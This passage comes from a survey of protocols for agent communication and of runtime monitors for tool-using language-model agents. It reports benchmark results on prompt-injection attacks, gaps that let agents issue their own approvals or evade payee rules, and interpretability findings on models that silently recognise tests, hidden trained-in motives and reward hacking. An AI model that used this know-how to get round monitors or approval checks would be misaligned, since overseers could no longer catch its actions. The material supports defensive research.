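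Christie and colleagues report no performance measurements for Kiko and leave the comparison with conventional systems to future work. They also note that the adapter handles only messages, so someone or something else has to detect physical events such as the arrival of a parcel. In *Jason+BSPL*, Baldoni, Christie and colleagues built a comparable adapter for the Jason language. It lets an agent pursue private goals through the messages that a protocol allows. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, present a wider set of software for this style of programming.

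### Priorities and conflicts in Langshaw

BSPL becomes wordy when more than one agent may supply the same information. If either the buyer or the seller may set the price, Singh's solution needs two versions of the request and two of the quote, with different labels on the price. Singh, Christie and Chopra (2026), in *Langshaw*, a paper they first presented at a conference in 2024, offer a higher-level language that replaces these labels with statements about authority and conflict. The name is Austin's middle name. Three lines from a purchase protocol show the main constructs:

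```
sayso   Seller > Buyer: price
nono    Accept  Reject
nogo    Reject  -/>  Instruct
```

Under the *sayso* line, either party may set the price, but the seller's choice prevails if both try at the same time. The *nono* line prevents an acceptance and a rejection from both happening in one run. Under the *nogo* line, the seller may not instruct the shipper after the buyer has rejected the quote, but may do so before the rejection or at the same moment.

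Priorities can also conflict. Suppose the buyer has priority over the item and the seller over the price. If they simultaneously send an acceptance and a quote for the same new order, and each supplies both values, both attempts fail.

These definitions assume a single shared record that all agents update in step, which no ordinary network provides. A compiler therefore translates Langshaw into BSPL. When the buyer has priority on an item, the compiler adds a parameter that lets the buyer hand the decision to the seller. The seller cannot choose the item until the buyer hands over the decision. An agent with lower priority thus has to wait, although in the original definition it could have tried at any time.

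The compiler turns a *nono* into *nil* labels, which again test only what the sender knows. Conflicts between two agents can therefore still occur, and a verifier has to rule them out before the protocol is used. In one faulty version of the purchase protocol, the designer left out the conflict between accepting and rejecting, so the buyer can accept the quote and later reject it while the shipper is delivering the goods.

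Singh and colleagues timed their verifier on 13 protocols on a laptop, averaging over ten runs. Checking liveness took 480 milliseconds for the purchase protocol, 902 for its faulty version, and less than 100 for each of the other 11. Checking safety took similar times. The verifier found two unsafe protocols and one that was not live. It keeps the search small by merging sequences of actions that lead to the same result, and even the largest search averaged about 50 states. The measurements therefore do not show how long it would take to check a protocol with dozens of roles, but a designer needs to run the check only once per version of a protocol.

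## Checking agents built on language models

BSPL and SCIFF work on messages with a declared type and named fields, such as a *quote* with a price of $12. A seller built on a large language model might write, "I can do the paperback for $12, and it usually ships within five days." This could be an offer or a remark about prices, and the word "usually" leaves unclear whether the seller has committed to delivering by a particular day. An observer has to decide what kind of event the sentence is before applying any rule to it.

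FIPA avoided this problem by making the type of act compulsory in every message. Newer protocols are less strict. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compares nine open-source protocols for agents built on language models. Every agent-to-agent protocol in the sample uses hybrid payloads, which can mix free text with structured data. Most of the nine support several predefined message formats, and two let the agents negotiate a format during the conversation.

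### What A2A and MCP specify

Anthropic released MCP (Model Context Protocol) in November 2024 to connect agents with tools and data. Google announced A2A (Agent2Agent) in April 2025 so that agents can find each other and delegate tasks. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, describe what the two protocols standardise. A2A messages use JSON-RPC 2.0, a common format for requests and replies between programs. Agents advertise their abilities on "Agent Cards", and every task passes through a fixed set of states:

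```
submitted → working → input-required → completed, failed, canceled or rejected
```

A2A also keeps each agent's internal state hidden from the others, as an open system requires.

According to Albayaydh and Zhao, neither protocol guarantees anything about the content of a negotiation, such as its fairness or efficiency. The task states they list also don't record what the agents owe each other. Suppose the sentence about the paperback arrives in a task with the state *input-required*. The buyer can tell from the state that the seller is waiting for an answer, but not whether $12 was an offer. A task marked *completed* is no evidence that a book has reached the buyer. But A2A allows extensions, so a marketplace could add typed quotes and acceptances with agreed meanings.

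### From a conversation to a verdict

To check an agent built on a language model, an observer records its messages and tool calls, extracts events from them, tests those events against the rules and responds to the result. Any of these steps can introduce errors.

The record of an agent's run may lack the information needed to check a rule. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of recorded runs and found that all three give the order of calls but no clock times, so they cannot show whether an agent met a deadline.

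A record of an agent's behaviour can also be wrong if it relies on the agent's own account. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied agents that read a database entry and then propose a change to it. One safeguard allows the change only if the entry still has the version number that the agent saw. The safeguard let through unsafe changes in 4.9% of 3,456 cases when it took this number from the agent's proposal, and in none when it used the number logged by the surrounding software. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen.

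Extraction is easiest for tool calls, because each call has a name and arguments. Kekatos and colleagues still misclassified some calls when they sorted them by keywords in the names. The keyword "ack", for "acknowledge", was meant to identify approvals but also matched tools for the messaging service Slack. Their program also mistook some calls that only read data for approvals or payments. Fixing both errors raised the share of successful attacks that their rules flagged from 61.6% to 70.1%, and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%. In a separate check, the corrected program classified 47 of 54 hand-labelled tool names exactly right.

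Free text is harder to check. In a bargaining experiment, Albayaydh and Zhao used a parser that looked for the word ACCEPT on a line of its own. It counted 3 of 30 free-text negotiations as failures, but the transcripts showed that two of them had ended in agreement. In one, an agent had stated "the agreed-upon allocation" without writing ACCEPT, and in the other, ACCEPT was on the same line as the terms. In the third, an agent had accepted its own counter-proposal. Correcting the two errors raised the success rate from 90% to about 97%. An earlier run with a worse parser had given 70%.

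Evaluation is the most dependable step. Kekatos and colleagues gave the same extracted events to four monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, and all four reported the same 347 violations. But this agreement doesn't test whether the events were extracted correctly or whether the rules are sensible.

The monitor may respond by logging the call, asking a person or refusing to carry out the call. After a refusal, the agent may either find a permitted way to finish the task or give up, so recordings of past runs can't show how many tasks a monitor would cause to fail if it could refuse calls.

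### Why general rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs

Kekatos and colleagues wanted to know how well a few general rules would work across many applications. They wrote five, all with the same form. An agent may delete something, switch off a protection, move money, send data out or operate a device only after an approval. For deletions, the rule is:

```
destructive(a)  →  approved(a) at some earlier time
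```

They replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, sometimes while under attack through material they read. The main results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Because there were so few harmless runs, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%. The rules also flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, which are made up of calls that look harmless one at a time. STAC has no harmless runs on which to measure false alarms.

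If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, false alarms at this rate would far outnumber real ones. In 10,000 runs, the rules would flag about 70 of the 100 attacks and 2,900 of the 9,900 harmless runs, so about 1 alarm in 42 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking calls.

The high rate comes mainly from the recordings. Each AgentDojo run contains a single message from the user, who states the task and cannot approve anything later. The condition "approved earlier" is therefore never true, and the rules flag every risky type of call. A list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which users talk with the agent throughout, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission from the user before the agent changes any data. But these permissions are in free text, so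 a monitor would first have to extract them.

Narrower rules did better because they used information that the recordings contain. One flags a bank transfer only if the payee has not appeared in earlier account data. Another flags an e-mail only if the recipient is not in the user's contacts or calendar.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any unapproved transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
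| Transfer to an unfamiliar payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Any unapproved export of data | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| E-mail to an unfamiliar recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The harmless samples are tiny, but across all the models in AgentDojo, a larger set, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs and added none. It still flags about a quarter of GPT-4o's harmless runs, because people sometimes pay someone new.

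These rules rely on the record of earlier results, which an attacker may be able to influence. A simple version of the payee rule was easy to evade. When Kekatos and colleagues changed it to rely only on answers to lookups the agent had actually made, the evasion they tested stopped working, and detections and false alarms did not change.

### Contracts written for one procedure

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) wrote detailed rules for particular procedures. (Two of the three work for Sponsio Labs, and their system, ContrAgent, was originally based on that company's software.) Each rule is a contract with two parts. The assumption is what the environment must provide, such as valid information about refund limits, and the guarantee is what the agent must then do. ContrAgent can thus report whether the agent or its environment was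 at fault.

In one example, the guarantee requires an approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but tries to refund $50, ContrAgent blocks the call before it takes effect. Some duties have no deadline, such as sending a confirmation after each refund. Like any monitor, ContrAgent can't determine whether the agent has met such a duty until the session ends.

The main test used SOPBench, in which customer-service agents must follow written procedures for banks, hotels, libraries and four other kinds of organisation. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks for each kind of organisation. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others.

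| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second model blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but it also stopped most of the permitted ones. ContrAgent noticeably reduced completions only in healthcare, where they fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after a refusal.

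Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. ContrAgent's false-alarm rate was below 1% for 19 of the models and at most 4.5% for the other four. It missed about a quarter of 5,435 unsafe runs, mainly because its contracts did not cover what had gone wrong. It caught only 54.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 95 unsafe runs, so the 98% in the live test is a poor guide to how it would do on other failures.

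ContrAgent's result on AgentDojo shows how much false alarms depend on the information behind a rule. Over 22 models, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. It thus stopped about 71% of the successful attacks, almost the same share that the five general rules flagged, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. The contracts had an advantage that few real deployments would have. Xiao and colleagues took the list of legitimate recipients and other targets partly from the benchmark's reference solution to each task. A marketplace operator has no answer key that lists the people a customer ought to pay. (A version with contracts learned from the attacks themselves did better still, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on those same attacks.)

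A monitor can also correctly report violations that hardly matter. Xiao and colleagues checked 37 rules from the written policies for customer-service agents in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. There was no task that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts without a violation. But one rule forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and 97–99% of Claude 3.7's otherwise successful runs broke this rule. With this rule excluded, Claude 3.7 completed 59%, 26% and 19% of the tasks in the three domains in all four attempts without a violation.

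Zheng and colleagues measured this trade-off by changing a database between an agent's decision and its action. They made 1,600 changes that did not affect whether the action was safe, such as an update to an audit field. A safeguard that reacted to any change in the system blocked the action every time, and one that reacted to any change in the relevant record blocked it 80% of the time. A safeguard that tested explicit safety conditions, such as "validation passed", never blocked it. That safeguard also blocked every unsafe action its conditions covered, but it missed all five hazards its conditions left out.

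### Several monitors over one stream of events

Some rules need more than one kind of evidence. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, give the example of an aircraft that flies under a protective medical marking and is therefore not allowed to carry military supplies. Checking this rule requires the time the aircraft received the marking, its position relative to the front line, and the free-text part of its cargo list. They built one monitor for order and deadlines, one for places and one for text, and ran all three on the same stream of events. A single tool call can make several facts true at once, and if the program that extracts these facts gives each one its own time step, every time limit counted in steps changes length without warning.

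The text monitor only searches for words from a fixed list, so the system treats its findings as presumed violations. The operator can have the system block these or refer them to a person. In simulated medical evacuations with nine violating and nine harmless runs, each monitor alone let through seven of the nine violations. The best pair of monitors let through three. All three together let through one when presumed violations were referred to a person, and none when the system blocked them. None of these combinations refused a harmless run. A simpler safeguard that judged each call separately let through six violations and refused three harmless runs.

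Zero false alarms in nine runs is weak evidence, since the true rate could be as high as 30%. The team therefore generated 400 random variations of the scenarios and again found no misses and no false alarms, which lowers the upper limit on each rate to about 2%. But the variations came from situations that the same people had designed around their own rules. The variations also exposed a mistake that had not shown up in the original 18 runs. Before the team corrected it, the system refused all 33 harmless runs in which the agent had obtained proper permission to open a data channel.

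Refusals were more frequent with a live model. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and ran 12 episodes in each setup. It reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 attacked episodes without the monitors and in none with them. But the monitors refused an average of 2.4 calls per attacked episode and 4.6 per harmless one. The team warns against comparing these numbers with the false alarms on prepared runs, because an agent can often work around a refused call. Only 1 of the 12 harmless episodes had reached a forbidden state without monitors, so most of the refusals were in episodes that would probably have ended safely without them.

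The team then looked for ways around its own monitors and found two gaps. Three tools could store a medical record without passing through the check on where records may go. The agent could also issue the approvals its rules required. To close the second gap, the system now records who issued each approval and ignores those from the agent. The same weakness affects any monitor that recognises approvals by name. In one STAC run, a call named *confirm_for_deletion* counted as approval for the deletion that followed, although the agent made both calls.

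### Bargaining and commitments between agents

The rules so far govern one agent's use of its tools, but Albayaydh and Zhao checked messages between two agents that bargained over 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued a unit of A at 2 points and a unit of B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, they earn 400 points in total, while an even split of both goods earns 300, or 75% of the maximum. The agents communicated in free text, structured messages, or structured messages that a checker screened before delivery. The checker enforced rules such as "each turn number is one higher than the last" and returned any message that broke one.

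| Model | Messages | Agreements in 30 trials | Mean share of maximum, when agreed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free text | 27 (29 after correction) | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured | 30 | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured and checked | 30 | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free text | 28 | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured | 30 | 83.5% | 6.6 |
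| Llama 4 Scout | Structured and checked | 30 | 82.8% | 5.8 |

With structured messages, every trial already ended in agreement, so the checker could not increase the number of agreements, and it barely changed the average result. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that it made results more consistent for both models. The drop in variation is substantial for Llama 3.1, but for Llama 4 Scout it is well within what chance could produce in 30 trials.

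Their results do not include how often the checker intervened, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. One printed rule would cause many false alarms if the checker applied it literally. It requires the shares the two agents claim in their latest offers to total no more than 100% of each good. If one agent asks for 70% of good A and the other replies by asking for 60%, the total is 130%, and the checker would reject an ordinary counter-offer.

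Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, come closest to the commitment approach. Two agents in the game Minecraft work together, each with information that the other lacks. In one task, agent A sees an order for a crafting table, and agent B sees which of them has to make it. One agent proposes its own steps together with the steps it wants from its partner. If the two agents' plans fit together, the software turns them into commitments. When B has to make the table, they are:

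```
C(A, B, true, B has received the planks)
C(B, A, B has received the planks, the table is in the order chest)
```

The software checks both results by reading the agents' inventories and the chest's contents. It records the handover as an event, so the condition stays true after B has used up the planks, as Singh's logic of commitments requires.

Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to write proposals in a compact notation, in JSON (a common data format) with the same fields, or in free text from which a further step extracted the plan. All three versions completed all 128 test cases. The median time to reach a commitment was 2.27 seconds with the compact notation, 7.07 with JSON and 7.13 with free text. JSON was as structured as the compact notation but about as slow as free text, so the time saved came from shorter messages rather than structure.

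In another test, the researchers replaced B's correct answer about who should make the table with a wrong one. In 480 trials, the agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled all of them, but no trial completed the original task because the wrong agent had made the table. A monitor that checked only the commitments would have reported perfect compliance. With correct answers, 419 of 480 trials succeeded.

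### Agents with different owners

The results for ContrAgent are the best evidence for judging agents by their observed behaviour. When Xiao and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with a weaker version, the agent with the procedure in its instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%. ContrAgent still blocked 98% with the same contracts, because it checks the agent's calls, not the model's internal activity. But completions of permitted tasks fell from 90% to 68%, because blocking bad calls doesn't make a weak agent better at its tasks.

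Most of these monitors sit between an agent and its own tools, so they, like the protocol filter for BSPL, give a buyer little assurance about a seller's agent. GenCoord connects two agents, but they share a goal and play in a world whose state the software can read directly. In the book purchase, the operator would have to rely on the courier's report.

The results also depend heavily on structured calls and on people who write good rules. Xiao and colleagues had a language model draft their contracts, but people inspected them before use. The contracts also do not cover harm done purely through what an agent writes, which accounts for about 29% of the STAC attacks. More capable models may extract events from text more reliably, but they can't determine what "usually ships within five days" commits a seller to if the seller and the buyer never agreed on it.

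A marketplace can avoid that question by letting agents bargain in free text while treating only typed messages as binding. Under this rule, a seller that promised free gift wrapping in conversation but left it out of the typed quote would owe the buyer only the book. Zhu and colleagues used a similar arrangement in one comparison, where two agents running on a DeepSeek model talked freely but the software recognised a proposal or an acceptance only by an explicit marker. Of the 768 trials, 766 succeeded.

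## Sincerity, intention and prediction: what behavioural specifications leave out

If only typed messages are binding, a seller can lie in free text without breaking a rule. Suppose it writes that another customer is about to take its last copy of a book, when it has forty copies and nobody else has asked. The buyer hurries to accept the quote, pays on day 3 and receives the book on day 7. The operator's record shows no violation, but without the lie the buyer might have found a cheaper copy elsewhere.

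Requiring a typed *inform* for such claims would catch this lie, because the seller would be committed to their truth. But some insincere messages never turn out to be false. A seller may quote $12 for a book it doesn't have and doesn't intend to get, just to learn which titles buyers want. If the buyer does not accept, the seller's commitment expires, and the log looks the same as it would after a genuine offer.

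Rules about behaviour also treat accidents and deliberate breaches alike. The late book is a violation whatever the cause, but the cause matters to a buyer deciding whether to order again. The seller will presumably repair a warehouse fault, whereas a program that puts small orders last will delay the next small order too. A longer record helps a little. If small orders are late whenever a large one comes in, and the large ones always arrive on time, the seller's program probably favours large orders. But the log cannot show whether the program's designer wanted this or never noticed it.

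A clean record is also weak evidence about situations that have not come up. Suppose the marketplace requires any seller that cancels a paid order to refund the buyer within two days. A seller that has completed 300 purchases without cancelling has a clean record on this rule only because the rule has never applied to it. Random sampling does not help, because the bound it gives covers only the kinds of purchase in the sample. An operator who publishes compliance figures should therefore include how often each rule applied.

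A buyer who knew the seller's beliefs and intentions could detect lies, tell accidents from policy and have some basis for predicting what the seller will do in a new situation. Several researchers have therefore tried to reintroduce beliefs and intentions in a form that outsiders can use.

### A public commitment to be sincere

Under Singh's 1999 semantics, a seller that informs a buyer of *p* publicly commits both to *p* being true and to believing it. To prove insincerity, an observer must therefore show that the seller did not believe *p*. Singh suggests looking for contradictory statements made at about the same time.

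This test needs the extra assumption that no agent can believe both statements. FIPA's logic of belief includes that assumption, but Singh's paper does not state it. The test also adds little, because a seller that contradicts itself about whether a book is in stock has already broken one of its two commitments to the truth. The observer can establish that without assuming anything about beliefs, and can find out which message was false by checking the warehouse.

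The sincerity commitment is more useful to an observer when a seller admits to a lie. Suppose a seller tells the buyer that the book is in stock, and later writes to a supplier that it didn't know at the time whether it was. Both statements can be true, since the book may have been on the shelf all along. But if the admission is true, the seller broke its sincerity commitment to the buyer, and if it is false, the seller broke its commitment to tell the supplier the truth. Either way, the observer has proof of a violation, though sellers will rarely make such admissions.

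Without an admission, the observer has to infer beliefs from conduct, which Singh calls a "more arduous route". A seller that claims to have a book and immediately orders a copy from a supplier looks insincere, but it may only be restocking. Promises raise the same difficulty, because under Singh's definitions a promise publicly commits its sender to intending to keep it. An airline that sells 120 tickets for 100 seats seems to break that commitment, and its sales records alone show the overbooking. However, the airline can reply that it intends to carry everyone who turns up and expects no more than 100 people. Singh therefore excludes these commitments from open systems.

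Sincerity commitments may still be worth writing into a marketplace's rules, because evidence from inside a company sometimes comes out, for example when a court orders it to disclose its program or an employee produces an e-mail. If the rules require only true statements and timely deliveries, such evidence could prove that a seller lied without proving that it broke any rule. A sincerity commitment would give the buyer grounds for a complaint.

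### Beliefs and goals attributed to roles

Some researchers wanted to keep mental terms because agents use them to reason. *Combining mental attitudes and public facts in an ACL semantics* objects that commitments have no clear definition and no connection with agents' reasoning. A buyer's program that plans by working out what others believe and want can do little with the bare fact that the seller owes a delivery.

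Boella, Damiano and colleagues (2006), in *ACL Semantics Between Social Commitments and Mental Attitudes*, describe the state of a dialogue by the beliefs and goals the participants publicly attribute to each other's roles. When the seller informs the buyer that the book is in stock, this is recorded as a belief of the seller's *role*. Similarly, journalists can hold a company to what its spokesperson has stated without asking what that person privately thinks. Nobody needs access to the agents' programs, and designers can reuse the logics and software built for FIPA, because these already work with beliefs and goals. *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* likewise replaces private attitudes with social ones.

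In a companion paper, *A Common Ontology of Agent Communication Languages* (2006), Boella and colleagues extend a logic of beliefs, desires and intentions with roles and dialogue sessions. An agent plays a separate instance of its role in each session, and both mental attitudes and commitments belong to that instance. This lets them translate mentalist and commitment-based definitions into one framework.

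The approach could make some of FIPA's conditions testable. FIPA forbids an *inform* when the sender thinks that the receiver already has a view on the matter. An observer cannot check this condition against private beliefs, but if the buyer has publicly acknowledged that the book is in stock, that belief is on record for its role, and a second *inform* from the seller would violate the condition.

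An observer who attributes beliefs and goals to a role learns nothing about the program behind it. If a seller invents a customer who wants the last copy of a book, that customer's existence becomes a belief of the seller's role, and the record is consistent as long as the seller keeps to the story. If a seller quotes $12, its role has the goal of delivering on those terms, whether the program later meets a warehouse fault or deliberately puts the order last. Separate instances of a role may also hide a contradiction. If the seller tells one buyer that the book is in stock and another that it is not, each instance has consistent beliefs, so the observer needs a further rule that compares sessions.

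### Meaning as a forecast

Nickles, Rovatsos and Weiß (2004), in *Empiric-rational Semantics of Agent Communication*, addressed prediction by defining the meaning of a message as a probability distribution over the events that follow it, which an observer learns from past interactions. Nickles, Rovatsos and colleagues (2007), in *The Empirical Semantics Approach to Communication Structure Learning and Usage*, give the example "Pay me the money". On their account, the meaning of paying lies in what people have come to expect after such a message, rather than in a fixed dictionary of payment terms or the speaker's mind. They treat an assertion as a request that the listener act from then on as if it were true.

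The observer stores these expectations in a tree. Each node is an event, each branch has a probability, and the probabilities of the branches leaving a node add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence of events. If buyers accept 40% of quotes and pay after 95% of acceptances, and the seller delivers on time after 90% of payments, a new quote has a 34.2% chance of ending in an on-time delivery.

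The probabilities rest on two assumptions. One is that patterns recur in similar contexts, so the learning algorithm predicts the next event from the last few. The other is that agents act towards the goals they have stated, at least for a while. (Nickles and colleagues note that this period can be very short, as with a trick question.) Their formula combines the two by taking an average, here in simplified form:

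```
new probability = (learned probability + usefulness for the stated goal) / 2
```

Usefulness runs from 0 to 1, and an event that achieves the goal scores 1. Suppose the seller has stated the goal of delivering on time, and that its past record after payment is as follows:

| Event after payment | Learned from the record | Usefulness | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery on time | 90% | 1 | 95% |
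| Late delivery | 8% | 0 | 4% |
| No delivery | 2% | 0 | 1% |

The adjustment is harmless here, but it makes forecasts for bad sellers far too high. A seller that has never delivered on time would get a forecast of 50%, because the formula averages its record of zero with a usefulness of 1. If it repeated the promise, a second round of averaging would raise the forecast to 75%. Nickles and colleagues allow redundant messages and intend them to have more effect, so a dishonest seller could improve its forecast just by repeating itself. An observer could avoid this by giving the stated goal less weight when the seller's record is poor.

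Lies distort the learned part of the model less. If sellers who write "last copy" usually offer another copy the next day, the observer learns to discount the phrase without knowing what any seller believes. Where the observer has no data, though, the tree starts by giving every possible action the same probability, so a forecast about the seller that has never had to pay a refund would depend almost entirely on what the seller says it will do.

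A forecast is also a poor substitute for a rule. If most sellers began to deliver on day 10, the learned meaning of "delivery by day 8" would shift to delivery around day 10, and the late book would count as early. Nickles and colleagues, whose account of expectations is based partly on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, describe in their 2007 article two ways to react when events disappoint an expectation. One can learn, by changing the expectation, or stubbornly keep it. A commitment is an expectation of the stubborn kind. The buyer has to keep insisting on day 8 however many sellers are late, because otherwise sellers could abolish a deadline by ignoring it.

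Learned meanings also depend on who learns them. A buyer who has dealt with three punctual sellers and an operator who has watched thousands of purchases will attach different probabilities to the same quote. Nickles and colleagues accept this, but it means two parties to a dispute may have no common definition to appeal to.

These objections do not apply if the buyer uses learned expectations only to decide whom to trade with, and the operator still judges violations by the published rules. Fischer and Rovatsos similarly combine rules and learned expectations in *An empirical semantics approach to reasoning about communication*. Their agents start from a given protocol and add observations of how others actually use it, because nobody can ensure that the others will follow it. Nickles and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that the trees in their original proposal could not express logical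 predicates, that the learning algorithm ignored agents' roles and organisations, and that they had not yet evaluated the approach with self-interested agents in a truly open system.

### Agents that check themselves

The seller's own program can observe things that no outsider can. Costantini (2021), in *Self-checking Logical Agents*, adds a layer that checks an agent's behaviour while it runs. The agent keeps a time-stamped history of the events it perceives, its actions and its internal events, such as adopting a goal. The checks are temporal logic rules about this history. If the agent detects that it has broken a rule, it tries to repair itself by changing its goals or code. Costantini built a prototype in DALI, a logic programming language for agents.

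One of the examples, a rule that the agent must deliver a product within *k* days of an order, fits the book purchase almost exactly. As printed, though, it has a mistake that would let the late book through. Costantini defines the operator for "eventually" so that it counts forward from the present moment, but the rule gives it the date of the order plus *k*, which adds the date twice. With a payment on day 3 and five days to deliver, the deadline would be day 11 instead of day 8. Another of Costantini's operators takes a fixed start and end, and gives the right result:

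```
always:  paid on day d  ⇒  delivered at some time from day d to day d + 5
```

If the seller checks only at this deadline, it will find the violation no sooner than the marketplace's monitor does. But it can also set itself earlier targets, such as handing the parcel to the courier by day 6. If the parcel is still in the warehouse that evening, the seller can switch to express delivery and keep its commitment. The designer chooses how often to run each check, so a seller could check for unsent parcels every hour and review its price list once a week.

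An agent of this kind could test its own sincerity. Its designer could add a rule that it never informs a buyer that a book is in stock unless its records show a copy at that moment. The agent would check this rule at each message, whereas Wooldridge and colleagues proved a similar property of a small program before it ran. The records may still be out of date because, as Costantini notes, an agent can describe the world only in terms of its own perceptions.

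The seller writes the checks and can remove them, so for the buyer they have the same weakness as a protocol filter on the seller's computer. Self-repair also makes past behaviour a worse guide to future behaviour, because an agent that rewrites its rules after a violation is no longer the program that produced the record. The change may well be an improvement, but the buyer cannot tell. The approach helps sellers that want to comply, and many do, since a late parcel usually costs them money too.

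### Whether internal state is still closed

Singh argued in 1999 that even someone who knew every detail of an agent's construction could not determine its beliefs. At the time, there was no method for reading beliefs out of a program that did not store them explicitly. Researchers now have partial methods for language models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that turns a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, into ordinary text.

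The method uses three copies of the model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second learns to describe an activation in words, and the third learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, on the reasoning that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of what was in it.

In a test of whether Claude, Anthropic's model, would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the descriptions suggested that the model thought it was being tested, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a set of standard programming problems and less than 1% in real conversations. A marketplace that places test orders would benefit from knowing whether its sellers recognise them. In another experiment, auditors had to find a hidden motive that Anthropic had trained into a model. They succeeded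 in only 12–15% of attempts with the method and in less than 3% without it.

The descriptions can also be wrong. Some mention phrases that are not in the text the model was reading. An auditor can catch these errors by checking the text, but cannot check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The amount of computation required also limits the method, since it generates hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for every activation it reads.

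Other internal evidence might help to separate deliberate breaches from accidents. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score on a task by cheating), and it built probes that detect the signal in real time. An agent that breaks a rule by mistake might lack such a signal, but a probe for cheating on tasks might not detect a seller's plan to deliver late.

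Anthropic has already used its translation method to audit two of its own models before release. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research that can help safety work within 18 months, and considers it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. This is partly because the team worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute also reports, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

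These results weaken Singh's claim that internal state would be uninformative even to someone who could inspect it. But a buyer would still need access to the seller's activations to use any of these methods, and those are on the seller's computer or its provider's. Open models are a partial exception, because a buyer could download the same model as the seller and use one of the translation tools that Anthropic has released for several open models. However, the activations also depend on the seller's private instructions and data, such as its lowest acceptable price, and the buyer could not reproduce the seller's activations without these.

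If the seller agreed, the provider that hosts its model could run the monitor and report the result to the marketplace. The buyer would then have to trust that report, much as it trusts a courier's claim of delivery. Even a perfect reading of the model might miss why the book was late. If the rule that puts small orders last is in an ordinary scheduling program, the language model that wrote the quote may have expected the parcel to go out on time.
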